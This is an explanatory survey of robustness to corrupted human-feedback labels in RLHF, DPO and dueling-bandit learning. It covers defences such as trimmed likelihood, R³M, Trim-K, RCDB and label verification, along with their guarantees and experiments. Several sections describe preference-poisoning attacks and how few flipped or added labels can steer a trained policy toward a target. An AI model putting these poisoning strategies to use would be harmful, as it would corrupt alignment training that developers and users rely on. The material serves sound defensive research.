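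Researchers usually define coverage for linear rewards, where each answer has d numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. A direction is a combination of features, such as "more polite" or "more polite and better sourced". The data have uniform coverage ξ if, in every direction, the squared difference between the two compared answers averages at least ξ over the dataset. In the example, this average is 0.99 for politeness and 0.01 for sources, so ξ = 0.01.

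Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound on the loss when an attacker can corrupt a share η of a dataset of numerical rewards. If there are d separate actions to learn about, at least one of them accounts for 1/d of the data or less. An attacker that targets only that action can corrupt a share of up to dη of its data. No algorithm can then guarantee a loss smaller than some constant times dη, even with unlimited data, and even if it chose in advance how often to sample each action. With 100 actions, corrupting 1% of the dataset is enough to control all the data for one of them.

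### Choosing a policy cautiously

Uniform coverage is a demanding requirement because it includes directions that no good policy needs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains how a pessimistic learner can work with less coverage. The learner computes a range of possible rewards for each answer and picks the answer with the highest lower bound. If every range contains the true reward, the chosen answer's reward is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the best answer's lower bound. The regret is therefore at most the difference between the best answer's true reward and its lower bound. Poor data about the other answers don't increase this limit on regret, so the dataset has to cover only one good policy.

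Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues apply this idea to corrupted preference data in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024). Their attacker inspects the dataset and rewrites up to a share η of it, answers as well as labels, and the learner knows η.

The method first fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights and the (1 − η) share of the comparisons that together give the highest likelihood. In practice, it alternates between setting aside the labels that the current weights make least probable and refitting the weights to the rest. Trimming can't recover the true reward in the source example after 46 flips, because the 27 remaining labels favouring sources now look improbable.

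When the data have uniform coverage, the learner can use the fitted reward directly. Otherwise it builds a confidence set of all rewards that explain the labels almost as well as the best fit. The allowed difference in average log-likelihood has one part that shrinks as the dataset grows and another, proportional to η, that does not. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set, measured relative to a reference policy because comparisons depend only on reward differences.

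How fast the loss in true reward falls with η depends on the coverage assumption:

| Assumption | What it requires | Loss grows roughly as | Value at η = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Enough comparisons in every direction | η | 0.0001 |
| Low relative condition number | Enough in the directions where a good policy differs from the reference | η^(1/4) | 0.1 |
| The same, plus a bounded generalised coverage ratio | Also that the data can reproduce the good policy's average features without extreme weights | √η | 0.01 |

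The last column omits all other factors, so it shows only how the rates compare. The relative condition number is the largest ratio, over all directions, of how much the good policy differs from the reference to how much the compared answers differ. If the good policy always cites sources, the reference never does, and both are equally polite, the ratio in the example is 1/0.01 = 100.

The η^(1/4) rate comes from the method used, and a better method might improve on it. Finding the worst reward in the confidence set requires knowing how the best achievable value changes as the reward changes. The algorithm that Mandal and colleagues build on returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so they have to infer those changes from noisy estimates, which reduces accuracy. Under the third assumption, they design an algorithm that provides the missing information.

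The constants can make these guarantees empty. The theorem for uniform coverage requires ξ to be at least 5η, so in the source example it applies only if the attacker can flip at most 0.2% of the labels, just under the 0.23% needed for a tie. Even then, the bound includes the factor exp(2L + √log(1/(2δη))), where L limits the size of the features and δ is the chance of failure. With L = 1 and δ = 5%, this factor is about 137, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the unstated constants are very small.

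Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, argue that the bounds of Mandal and colleagues are either suboptimal or have gaps in their proofs. They study an attacker that changes only labels, and show that both RLHF with linear rewards and DPO with a similar class of policies reduce to estimating the weights in a logistic regression. Their bound also grows with the relative condition number.

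They also find that privacy protection can help an attacker. Suppose a company flips each label with probability 25% so that nobody can be sure what a given person chose. With a reward gap of 1, the share of labels favoring the better answer falls from 73.1% to 61.6%. An attacker who acts after this step can create a tie by flipping 11.6% of the labels, but one who acts before it must flip 23.1%.

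A pessimistic learner needs η, or an upper limit on it, to set its level of caution. Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this requirement in general when coverage is incomplete. If the assumed η is too small, the confidence set may leave out the true reward, and if it is too large, the learner may reject a good policy that the data support. Online learners can sometimes adapt to an unknown amount of corruption, so learning from a fixed dataset is strictly harder in this respect.

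Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the approach to n agents, each with its own preferences. The goal is now an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The error is the sum of what each agent could still gain by doing so. This error grows roughly as nη under uniform coverage, and as n√η if the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it. Computing these equilibria is impractical in general, but a faster algorithm achieves the √η rate for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

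### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, try to locate the wrong labels. Their method, R³M, gives every label i its own adjustment δᵢ and assumes that

P(label i) = σ(reward of the recorded winner − reward of the recorded loser + δᵢ).

A genuine label has δᵢ = 0. A large positive δᵢ explains why someone recorded a bad answer as the winner without changing either answer's reward. Since adjustments could explain away any label, the method charges a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each one. For a given reward gap g between the recorded winner and loser, the best adjustment is

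δᵢ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0}.

The method therefore adjusts for a label only if the fitted reward makes that label improbable enough. Beyond that threshold, the label's influence on the reward stays at λ, whereas in ordinary fitting it would keep growing towards 1 as the label became less probable.

Their main theorem bounds the squared error of the fitted reward by a constant times

(4s + C₀M)/n,

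where s is the number of altered labels, n the size of the dataset, M the number of request–answer combinations and C₀ a constant. As with repeated labels on one pair, the error tends to zero if s stays fixed or grows like √n, but not if the attacker can alter a fixed share. In that case s = ηn, and the bound never falls below a multiple of η.

The theorem offers less protection than this suggests, because it averages error over the comparisons in the dataset and rare comparisons hardly affect the average. In the source example, 46 flips change the estimated weight from 1 to −1, a squared error of 4, but only 1% of comparisons involve sources, so the average is 0.04. The learned reward can therefore have a low average error while the policy is wrong on every request. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the paper gives no guarantee for the final policy. The theorem also assumes that no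 adjustment exceeds a fixed size. This excludes an attacker that forces a label to a chosen value, which would take an infinite adjustment.

The theorem also does not show that the adjustments help, because its guarantee is for ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with bounded rewards. The theorem sets λ to 1/n in a loss averaged over n labels, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the single-label formula above. At that value, the penalty always outweighs the benefit, so every fitted adjustment is zero.

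The experiments supporting the adjustments used smaller penalties. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on preference labels after flipping those with the largest reward gaps. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the HalfCheetah robot trained with R³M earned 21% of the reward it could earn if trained on the true reward function, compared with 9% for ordinary fitting. With 6.25% flipped, ordinary fitting did slightly better, at 94% against 90%. R³M usually helped, but neither method withstood having a quarter of the labels flipped.

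*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) later combined the same kind of adjustment with a pessimistic choice of policy.

### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai's defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if someone had flipped them, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. It doesn't try to find the labels that were actually flipped.

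The defence relies on a property of DPO with log-linear policies, which give each answer a probability proportional to e^(θ·ψ), where ψ is the answer's feature vector and θ the weights to learn. Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let p be the probability that the current policy implies for the recorded label. The comparison contributes

β(p − 1)v

to the gradient, the vector that determines the next training step. If an attacker flips the label, the contribution becomes βpv. The difference is βv, whatever p is. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training, and the defender can calculate the length of that shift, β‖v‖, before training starts. Flipping a label only reverses the sign of v, so the attacker can't disguise a comparison's score this way.

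Trim-K ranks the comparisons by this score, deletes the top K and runs DPO on the other N − K. The resulting gradient can differ from the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset for two reasons, and the bound has a term for each:

- The cost of trimming is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K deleted scores and δ is the highest score that remains. The defender pays this even if nobody attacked.
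- The surviving damage is at most Kδ/(N − K), which is what the attacker can do by flipping K of the comparisons that Trim-K kept.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, K is 50, the 50 highest scores are 1.5 and all the others are 0.2. Trimming lowers the most that flips can shift the gradient from 0.075 to about 0.011. But deleting the comparisons may itself shift the gradient by as much as 0.085, so the total bound is about 0.096, worse than the 0.075 for ordinary DPO. The Trim-K bound is always worse under these formulas, because it contains S/N, which is the whole bound for ordinary DPO, plus other terms. The worst-case bound alone is therefore no reason to prefer Trim-K to ordinary DPO, though the actual shift from deleting comparisons may be far below its limit, for example when they carry much the same information as the rest.

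Yang, Xu and Lai turn the bound on the gradient into one on the trained policy by dividing it by the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly the data constrain the weights. They assume that training stays within a limited region and that the remaining comparisons cover every direction in which the weights move. Poor coverage makes the curvature small and the guarantee weak. An optional penalty for moving away from the starting policy increases the curvature but adds another error. A softer version, Soft-Trim-K, gives less weight to high-scoring comparisons instead of deleting them.

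All these guarantees concern how close the learned policy is to the one DPO would have learned from the clean labels, not how well it performs on the true reward. If the clean dataset was too small or left out important comparisons, even a perfect defence would reproduce the mistakes DPO would have made with the clean labels. Mandal and colleagues' guarantee goes further by bounding the loss of true reward.

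### How Trim-K performed

Yang, Xu and Lai trained simple log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit replies from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In the attacks they flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured the KL divergence between each policy and the one that DPO learned from clean labels, using 100 candidate replies for each request. Lower values mean a closer match.

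| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the highest scores | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes. Against the targeted attack it did worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons and also discarded many genuine labels. Adding the penalty reduced the divergence to 0.118, but most of that improvement came from the penalty, which gave 0.130 on its own. WDPO, a method designed for preferences that differ between groups or change over time, did better than both, with a divergence of 0.103.

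The last row shows the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. The researchers set its flip rate to 30% for all three attacks. When there was no attack, they set it to zero, which makes the loss the same as ordinary DPO. It was the best method against random flips but the worst in the table against the other two attacks. At a flip rate of 30%, it magnifies every departure from an even split by a factor of 2.5, including departures that the attacker created.

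A further test compared Trim-K, which chooses comparisons to delete by score, with deleting the same number at random, using the penalty in both cases. Trim-K gave a divergence 0.028 lower than random deletion when the attacker flipped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, and 0.009 lower under the targeted attack. Random deletion did slightly better when the labels were flipped at random or left clean.

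In tests on three datasets with 6,000 training comparisons each, the defences with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the targeted attack flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. When it flipped only 5%, they did worse than ordinary DPO on all three datasets, because the defence moved the policy further than the attack did.

In one test of a wrong K, the defender prepared for 48,000 flips when there were none. Trim-K ended 0.018 from the clean policy and Soft-Trim-K ended 0.007 from it. In another test, the attacker flipped 20% of the labels while the defender's guess ranged from 0% to 32%. At every guess, Trim-K with the penalty stayed closer to the clean policy than ordinary DPO did. Without the penalty, trimming generally did more harm as K rose, even when K was at least the true number of flips.

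A developer can't safely choose K by seeing which value works best. In one test, K was chosen this way for each method and dataset, using the clean policy as a guide, which a real defender would not have. Only 15 of the 36 selected values were at least 20%, the true share of flipped labels. The other 21 worked well in the test but had no guarantee, because the theorem requires K to be at least the number of flips.

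The method is also harder to justify for a full language model, because the shift caused by a flip changes as the model learns. A score calculated before training may therefore miss the comparisons that are most dangerous later.

### How many labels an attacker must change

The fixed shift also limits what an attacker can achieve. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai consider an attacker that wants DPO to learn a particular policy. Let g be the total gradient of the clean loss at that policy. Training settles there only if the flips cancel g. Each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, because no feature vector is longer than 1, so the attacker needs at least

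‖g‖/(2β)

flips. If it accepts a remaining gradient of length up to ε, the minimum is (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β).

In the source example, suppose β = 1, the starting policy is indifferent to sources and there is no extra penalty. At the policy that reverses the weight on sources, the 100 relevant comparisons give a gradient of length about 46, and the other 9,900 add nothing. The lower bound is 23 flips, because it allows for each flip shifting the gradient by 2. Each flip here shifts it by only 1, so the attacker needs 46. Another 100,000 comparisons about politeness would not change the bound or the number needed, but more comparisons about sources would raise both.

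This lower bound applies to reaching one chosen policy. An attacker that only wants to cause harm can pick whichever bad policy requires the fewest flipped labels, so a defender would need the smallest value of the bound over all policies it considers unacceptable.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derive a similar minimum for an attacker that adds comparisons to a dataset instead of flipping labels. If D is the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the starting policy, λ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the start, and n the number of existing comparisons, DPO requires roughly

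3.6λD² − n

added comparisons when the attacker must hit the target exactly. The existing comparisons count *against* the minimum because, in the most favourable case for the attacker, they already support its target. With λ = 1 and D = 10, the formula gives zero once the dataset has about 360 comparisons. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is empty for large datasets unless the target is far from the starting policy. With 100,000 comparisons and λ = 1, D would have to exceed about 167.

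They also prove an upper limit on the number of comparisons an attacker needs to add, and that limit does grow with the dataset. But an upper limit shows only that this many comparisons are enough, not that the attacker needs that many, so a developer can't conclude from these results that a large dataset is safe.

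## Limiting the total number of flips in online learning

In a fixed dataset, an attacker can concentrate its flips on whatever the data cover worst, and the learner cannot collect more labels there. An online learner can, but it loses reward for every poor answer it shows, and a strong attacker can interfere just when the learner tries something new. The natural limit in this setting is the total budget C, the most labels an attacker can flip over all T rounds.

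The usual model for this kind of learning is the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two options in each round and sees only a label marking the winner. In the version that Di and colleagues study, each round starts with a new request, and a strong attacker can flip the label. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so the learner has d weights to find.

### Giving less weight to unfamiliar comparisons

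The algorithm, Robust Contextual Dueling Bandit (RCDB), begins each round by fitting the d weights to all the labels so far. It then scores every pair of answers by adding their estimated rewards and a bonus, and shows the pair with the highest score. The bonus is larger when the learner knows little about how the two answers differ in reward, which keeps the learner exploring.

To calculate the bonus, RCDB measures how unfamiliar a comparison is. This uncertainty is √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where φ is the difference between the two answers' features and Σ is a matrix that adds up the earlier comparisons. The uncertainty is high when few earlier pairs differed in the same features. A flip does the most damage in such comparisons, because few other labels can offset it.

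RCDB therefore gives each comparison a weight of

w = min{1, τ / uncertainty},

where τ is a cap that the developer sets in advance. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they cite a source, and the uncertainty is 1/√(1 + n), where n is the total weight of earlier comparisons about sources. With τ = 0.1, the first such comparison has an uncertainty of 1 and gets a weight of 0.1. Once n reaches 99, the uncertainty is 0.1 and new comparisons get full weight.

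If we measure the learner's error in each direction relative to the amount of data there, flipping a label adds at most the comparison's weight times its uncertainty. In the example, this product is 0.1 for both the first and the hundredth comparison. C flips can therefore add at most τC, no matter when the attacker makes them. The weight depends only on the two answers and the earlier rounds, so flipping a label cannot change that label's weight.

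RCDB does not try to identify false labels, so its protection against them also reduces the weight of genuine labels on unfamiliar comparisons. Di and colleagues set τ in proportion to √d/C, which keeps τC at about √d, no more than the error that ordinary human inconsistency already causes. But a larger C then means a smaller τ, so the learner needs more comparisons in a new direction before it can rely on them, and it accumulates regret in the meantime.

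### How regret grows with the number of flips

With high probability, RCDB's regret is at most

Õ((d√T + dC)/κ).

The symbol Õ hides constant factors and logarithms. The new quantity, κ, is the smallest slope of σ over the reward gaps that can occur (Yang, Lyu and colleagues call it α). The slope matters because the learner has to turn win rates into reward gaps. Lowering an answer's win rate by one percentage point changes the inferred gap by 0.04 if the two answers are tied, but by 0.92 if that answer is ahead by 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 1/κ is about 5 when no gap exceeds 1 and about 150 when gaps can reach 5.

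The first term is the regret from learning with honest labels, and the second is the extra regret from the flips. The terms are added, so the flips do not multiply the first term. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of weighting for numerical rewards, where some earlier algorithms had a corruption term of dC√T.

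Suppose there are ten features and a million rounds. Leaving out κ, constants and logarithms, the two terms are:

| Flips (C) | Share of labels | Ordinary learning (d√T) | Cost of flips (dC) | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.01 |

A thousand flips add as much to the loss bound as ordinary learning does. With 100,000 flips, the bound rises to a loss of about 1 per round, which an assistant choosing between A and B could achieve by tossing a coin. Under the older dC√T term, 100 flips would have raised the bound that high.

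These figures show how regret grows, but they make the guarantee look stronger than it is. With the constants and logarithms from the proof, κ = 1, a weight vector of length at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for 1,000 flips is about 4 million, which is the largest regret possible in this model over a million rounds. Even κ = 1 is more favourable than any Bradley–Terry problem allows, because the slope there never exceeds 1/4. With 4,000 features, d√T alone is 4 million after a million rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing even if no labels are flipped.

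No algorithm can improve on this growth rate in general. Di and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, and any T that is at least both dC and 4d²/25, there is a problem on which the regret is at least a constant times (d√T + dC)/κ. The dC part comes from their coin-toss attack. For the d√T part, they use a problem with no flipped labels in which every weight is either Δ or −Δ, with Δ = √(d/T)/20. Weights this small affect the labels so little that T rounds are not enough to determine the weights' signs reliably. The factor 1/κ comes from rescaling the problem. Flattening the curve by a factor of κ and multiplying every reward by 1/κ leaves the labels' probabilities unchanged but multiplies the regret by 1/κ.

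The proof uses a curve that is a straight line around one half, so it does not rule out a better bound under the Bradley–Terry model. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, removes κ from the √T term. As a learner improves, it mostly compares good answers with each other, so the gap between them is near zero and the slope is near its maximum. RCDB-S estimates the slope at each comparison instead of assuming the worst slope throughout. The corruption term still contains 1/κ, because a strong attacker can save its flips for comparisons between very unequal answers.

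If the attacker can flip a fixed share η of the labels, then C = ηT and the corruption term becomes dηT, so the average regret per round no longer shrinks as the run gets longer. The lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. For η up to 1/d, some problem forces an average loss proportional to dη, the same quantity that Zhang and colleagues found for fixed datasets. At η = 1/d, the loss per round no longer depends on d, and a larger budget can only help the attacker. This threshold is 10% of the labels for ten features and 0.1% for a thousand, well below the 100% that unbounded corruption allows (C = T).

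### When the learner does not know the limit

RCDB needs a value of C to set τ. If the developer doesn't know the true value, Di and colleagues replace it with a tolerance threshold C̄, a guess at the most flips the attacker will make. If the attacker makes no more than C̄ flips, regret is at most Õ((d√T + dC̄)/κ). This bound depends on C̄ and not on the actual number of flips, so in the example above, setting C̄ to 10,000 raises the bound from 10,000 to 110,000 even if nobody flips a label.

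If the attacker makes more than C̄ flips, the guarantee is only O(T), the most any learner could lose. RCDB then has no useful guarantee, but the theorem does not show that it fails as soon as C exceeds C̄.

Setting C̄ = √T looks like a good choice, because dC̄ then equals d√T and the protection increases the regret bound by at most a constant factor. He et al. prove that a learner can't do much better. If an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most R, an attacker with a budget of order R/d can make its regret proportional to T. The best possible R is about d√T, so an algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data can fail once C reaches the order of √T.

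Their proof concerns numerical rewards, but the same idea applies to preference labels. Suppose an assistant chooses between answers A and B, and its expected regret is R when A is better by 1 and no labels are flipped. Each appearance of B adds 1 to the regret, so B appears R times on average. Now suppose B is better by 1, and the attacker flips every label that compares A with B. The assistant receives data with the same distribution as before, since comparing an answer with itself gives a coin toss in both cases. It therefore still shows B only R times on average and A the other 2T − R times, but now each appearance of A adds 1 to the regret.

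The attacker has to act only when the learner compares A with B, so it needs at most R flips on average. If R is 10,000 and T is a million, the attacker can cause a regret of 1,990,000 out of a possible 2,000,000 by flipping an average of no more than 1% of the labels. The learner is vulnerable because it does well on honest data. Once it has strong evidence that A is better, it rarely compares A with B again, so the attacker has few labels to flip.

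With d options, the attacker can do even better by hiding the option the learner tries least, which is why the theorem's budget is R/d. In He and colleagues' construction, one option is worth 1/4 and the others appear to be worth 1/8. One of these others is really worth 3/8, but the attacker lowers its reward to 1/8 each time the learner tries it. The learner can't distinguish this from a problem with no attacker in which the option worth 1/4 is the best, so it loses 1/8 in almost every round.

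A developer can tolerate more flips by accepting more regret on clean data. He and colleagues give the example of an algorithm whose clean regret grows as T^0.75 instead of √T. With a million rounds and ten features, its clean regret R is about 32,000, and the threshold R/d is about 3,200 flips. Their own algorithm achieves this trade-off up to logarithmic factors when C̄ is set to R/d, and no algorithm with the same clean regret can tolerate a much larger attack.

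Some papers state a guarantee that covers every value of an unknown C, but it is trivial when C is large. For example, Liu, Tajdini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that setting C̄ = √T gives a bound of order √T + C² for every C, ignoring the dependence on d. Once C exceeds √T, C² exceeds T, and the bound holds only because the learner can lose at most a constant amount per round.

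### Attackers that must commit before the learner chooses

A weak attacker needs a larger budget for this strategy, because it must commit to its flips before the learner picks a pair. If the learner compares A with B in only a few randomly chosen rounds, the attacker would have to commit to flipping that comparison in nearly every round. All of those commitments count toward its budget, including those for rounds when the learner picks another pair.

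For numerical rewards with a fixed set of actions, Liu and colleagues work out how much this helps. The best achievable corruption term is dC against a strong attacker and √d·C∞ against a weak one, where d is the number of features and C∞ is the sum over rounds of the largest corruption the attacker planned for any action. With 100 features and the same total corruption, the term is ten times smaller against a weak attacker.

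The learner gets this advantage only by being unpredictable. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm can still suffer a loss of order dC∞, because an attacker that can predict the next action doesn't need to see it. Their algorithm works in phases, drops actions that perform clearly worse, and draws each action at random from a distribution chosen at the start of the phase. Some earlier algorithms were almost the same but fixed how many times to try each action, and a deterministic version of them loses the advantage. RCDB also has no random step, so an attacker that knows the algorithm, its data and the next request can calculate which pair it will show.

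The learner also has much less need to know the limit. According to Liu and colleagues, a general method can convert an algorithm that knows C∞ into one that doesn't, losing a factor of log T. Against a strong attacker, an algorithm that doesn't know C can't have regret that grows only linearly in C for every C at once. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* could do without a known limit because its attacker commits first.

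The same is true of earlier work on preference labels. Di and colleagues describe a 2021 algorithm by Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil that chooses among a fixed list of K answers and doesn't need the number of corrupted labels as an input. Its corruption term is K²C divided by the smallest gap between the best answer and any other. Saha and Gaillard later reduced this term to C. In both papers the attacker acts before the learner selects a pair, which Di and colleagues consider unrealistic. A dishonest labeller is a strong attacker because they read both answers before choosing a label.

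### Why a logarithmic number of corruptions can be enough

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a strong attacker can defeat any order-optimal bandit algorithm with a number of corruptions that grows only as log T, which is about 14 for a million rounds, before constant factors. This seems to contradict RCDB's guarantee, because RCDB is also supposed to be near-optimal, yet it tolerates about √T flips, or 1,000 for the same million rounds.

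Their setting has K actions with numerical rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a bad action as its target and replaces the reward with zero whenever the learner tries any other action. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or the learner's algorithm. Since every other action now appears worthless, a good learner soon chooses the target almost every time, and the attacker rarely has to change a reward. If the target's average reward is μ, the expected number of corruptions is of order (K − 1) log T/μ².

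One difference between the two results is that Rangi and colleagues limit the *expected* number of corruptions, while Di and colleagues' C limits the number in every run. Under an expected limit, the attacker might need many more corruptions in an unlucky run. This difference accounts for only a constant factor, so it doesn't explain the conflict. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches twice its average at most half the time. In the example with A and B, an attacker that must stop after 2R flips therefore still succeeds completely in at least half of the runs, and the expected regret is at least T − R.

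The explanation is that the papers define "optimal" differently. Rangi and colleagues hold the problem fixed and let T grow. The gaps between actions stay the same size, so a good learner needs few tries to detect them, and the best algorithms have clean regret of order log T. Di and colleagues, like He and colleagues, fix T and look for the hardest problem, where the gaps may be tiny and the best possible regret is of order d√T.

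Both results fit the rule that the number of corruptions an attacker needs is roughly proportional to the learner's clean regret. A learner that tries inferior actions only about log T times can be fooled with about log T corruptions. A learner that can withstand √T flips must check inferior answers about √T times, even on an easy problem that a few dozen comparisons would settle. In the example with A and B, any learner that keeps its regret well below T against 1,000 flips must have a clean regret of more than 500.

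Rangi and colleagues also show that the attacker can't always succeed with fewer corruptions. They examine Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard algorithm that picks the action whose average reward plus a bonus is highest. An action's bonus grows while it goes untried, so UCB eventually returns to every action, whatever the rewards. For large enough T, it tries each one at least log(T/2) times, or about 13 times in a million rounds. If the total corruption grows more slowly than log T, UCB's average regret still tends to zero. This is weak protection, and the paper mainly proposes letting the learner verify some of the rewards.

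### When only the worst outcomes count

All these bounds apply to average reward. A developer may care more about rare bad outcomes, such as the few conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai judge a policy by its conditional value-at-risk, the average reward over the worst fraction u of outcomes (for example, the worst 5%).

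Their algorithm uses the same weighting as RCDB but compares each new trajectory with a fixed reference. When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, the main terms of the regret bound are

Õ((d/κ)√(T/u) + dC/(κu)).

Compared with RCDB, the regret term for ordinary learning is larger by a factor of 1/√u, and the term for flips by a factor of 1/u. With u = 1%, these factors are 10 and 100. In the example with ten features and a million rounds, the learning term rises to 100,000, and the term for 1,000 flips rises to a million. The two terms are equal at 100 flips, compared with 1,000 before.

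The two factors differ because an attacker can choose where to put its errors. Suppose a policy leads to a harmful outcome 1% of the time, and the learner overestimates the reward of that outcome by 0.5. This error changes the policy's estimated average reward by only 0.005, but it changes the estimated average over the worst 1% by 0.5. Ordinary errors fall on harmful and harmless outcomes alike, so their effect on the score grows more slowly. The formula is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that an attacker can always cause this much damage.

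Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated problem with nine options, 6,000 episodes and u = 20%. Against four kinds of attack with 20 flips each, its average total regret was between 2,603 and 2,700. A version that allowed for the same number of flips but weighted every label equally averaged between 5,367 and 5,505.

The test also included a version that assumed all the labels were honest. It could have lower regret than either robust method because it considered a smaller range of possible rewards and so explored less. But in every run with 80 flips, that range excluded the true reward at some point. The robust methods' ranges contained it throughout, so their guarantee still applied, though in this test keeping the guarantee could reduce the reward earned by more than the attack did.

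## Trusted labels, cross-checks and limits on where corruption occurs

Limiting the number of flipped labels is enough for a guarantee but isn't necessary. An attacker who can rewrite almost every label may still do little harm if the learner has a few labels known to be genuine, or some information about where corruption can't occur.

### Checking a few labels

Rangi and colleagues, who showed how few corruptions can defeat a standard bandit algorithm, also propose a remedy. Their learner chooses among K actions with numerical rewards and faces a strong attacker with no limit on corruption. In any round, the learner can pay to see the true reward through a secure channel or an audit. The simplest version of their algorithm checks every reward while it looks for the best action. Once the chance of choosing the wrong action falls to 1/T, it repeats the chosen action for the rest of the run.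 It ignores unchecked rewards, so corrupting them doesn't affect its choices.

If action i falls short of the best one by Δᵢ, the expected number of checks is at most a constant times the sum of (log T)/Δᵢ² over the inferior actions. The regret is at most a constant times the sum of (log T)/Δᵢ over the same actions, which is the best possible order even without an attack. The method works because the checks give the learner evidence that the attacker cannot change, while the impossibility result assumes the learner has only labels that the attacker can change.

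The proof covers numerical rewards. Extending it to preference labels is an inference, but an easy one, because a verified label on A against B is simply a biased coin toss that the attacker can't touch. If A is better by Δ, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value) says that the majority of n verified labels is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2n(σ(Δ) − 1/2)²).

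| Reward gap | Verified labels for a 1% chance of error | For a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 154 | 461 |
| 0.2 | 928 | 2,782 |

The inequality is cautious. An exact calculation for a gap of 1 shows that 23 labels already bring the chance of error below 1%.

Suppose the learner knows that the gap is 1 and has a million rounds. It verifies 130 comparisons of A with B, at a regret of 1 each, and then shows the winner against itself in every remaining round. The probability that the winner is B is at most one in a million. Showing B against itself has a regret of 2 per round, so the remaining rounds add at most 2 to the expected regret, for a total of at most 132. Without verified labels, every learner has a regret of at least a million in one of the two worlds. A learner that doesn't know the gap has to keep verifying comparisons until one answer's lead is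 too large to be luck.

Stopping earlier saves checks but increases the expected total loss. After 23 checks, the learner picks B about 0.9% of the time, and the expected loss over the rest of the run is about 17,000. More generally, Theorem 2 of Rangi and colleagues shows that a learner that uses fewer than order log T checks can't keep its regret to order log T. In the proof, the attacker sets every unchecked reward to zero, so only the checks carry information. The chance of choosing a wrong action then falls no faster than exponentially with the number of checks, and it has to fall to about (log T)/T before the regret over T rounds is as low as log T.

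The theorem's exact threshold needs correcting. It divides by the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two actions, which is zero if two poor actions are identical. The threshold would then be infinite, so the theorem would contradict the paper's own algorithms. With two different actions, the problem doesn't arise.

Theorem 3 covers a second algorithm, Secure-UCB, which spreads its checks over the run and achieves the same rates whatever the attacker does, but with large constants. It keeps checking an action until it has more than 1,200 log T/Δ² genuine rewards for it, where Δ is its cautious estimate of the smallest gap. With a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, it needs at least 66,000 checks of the best action alone.

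### When the number of checks has a limit

Theorem 4 seems to contradict Theorem 3. If the learner can make at most B checks, with B at least K, and the attacker has no limit, the regret is at least a constant times

T√(K/B).

When B is only about log T, this bound is not far below T. Theorem 3 applies to fixed gaps between actions as the run gets longer, while Theorem 4 concerns the hardest problem for a given B. In that problem, one action is better than the rest by ¼√(K/B), which is too little for B checks to detect reliably, and the attacker replaces every unchecked reward with a coin toss. The bound falls to √(KT), the usual worst-case rate without an attacker, only when B is proportional to T.

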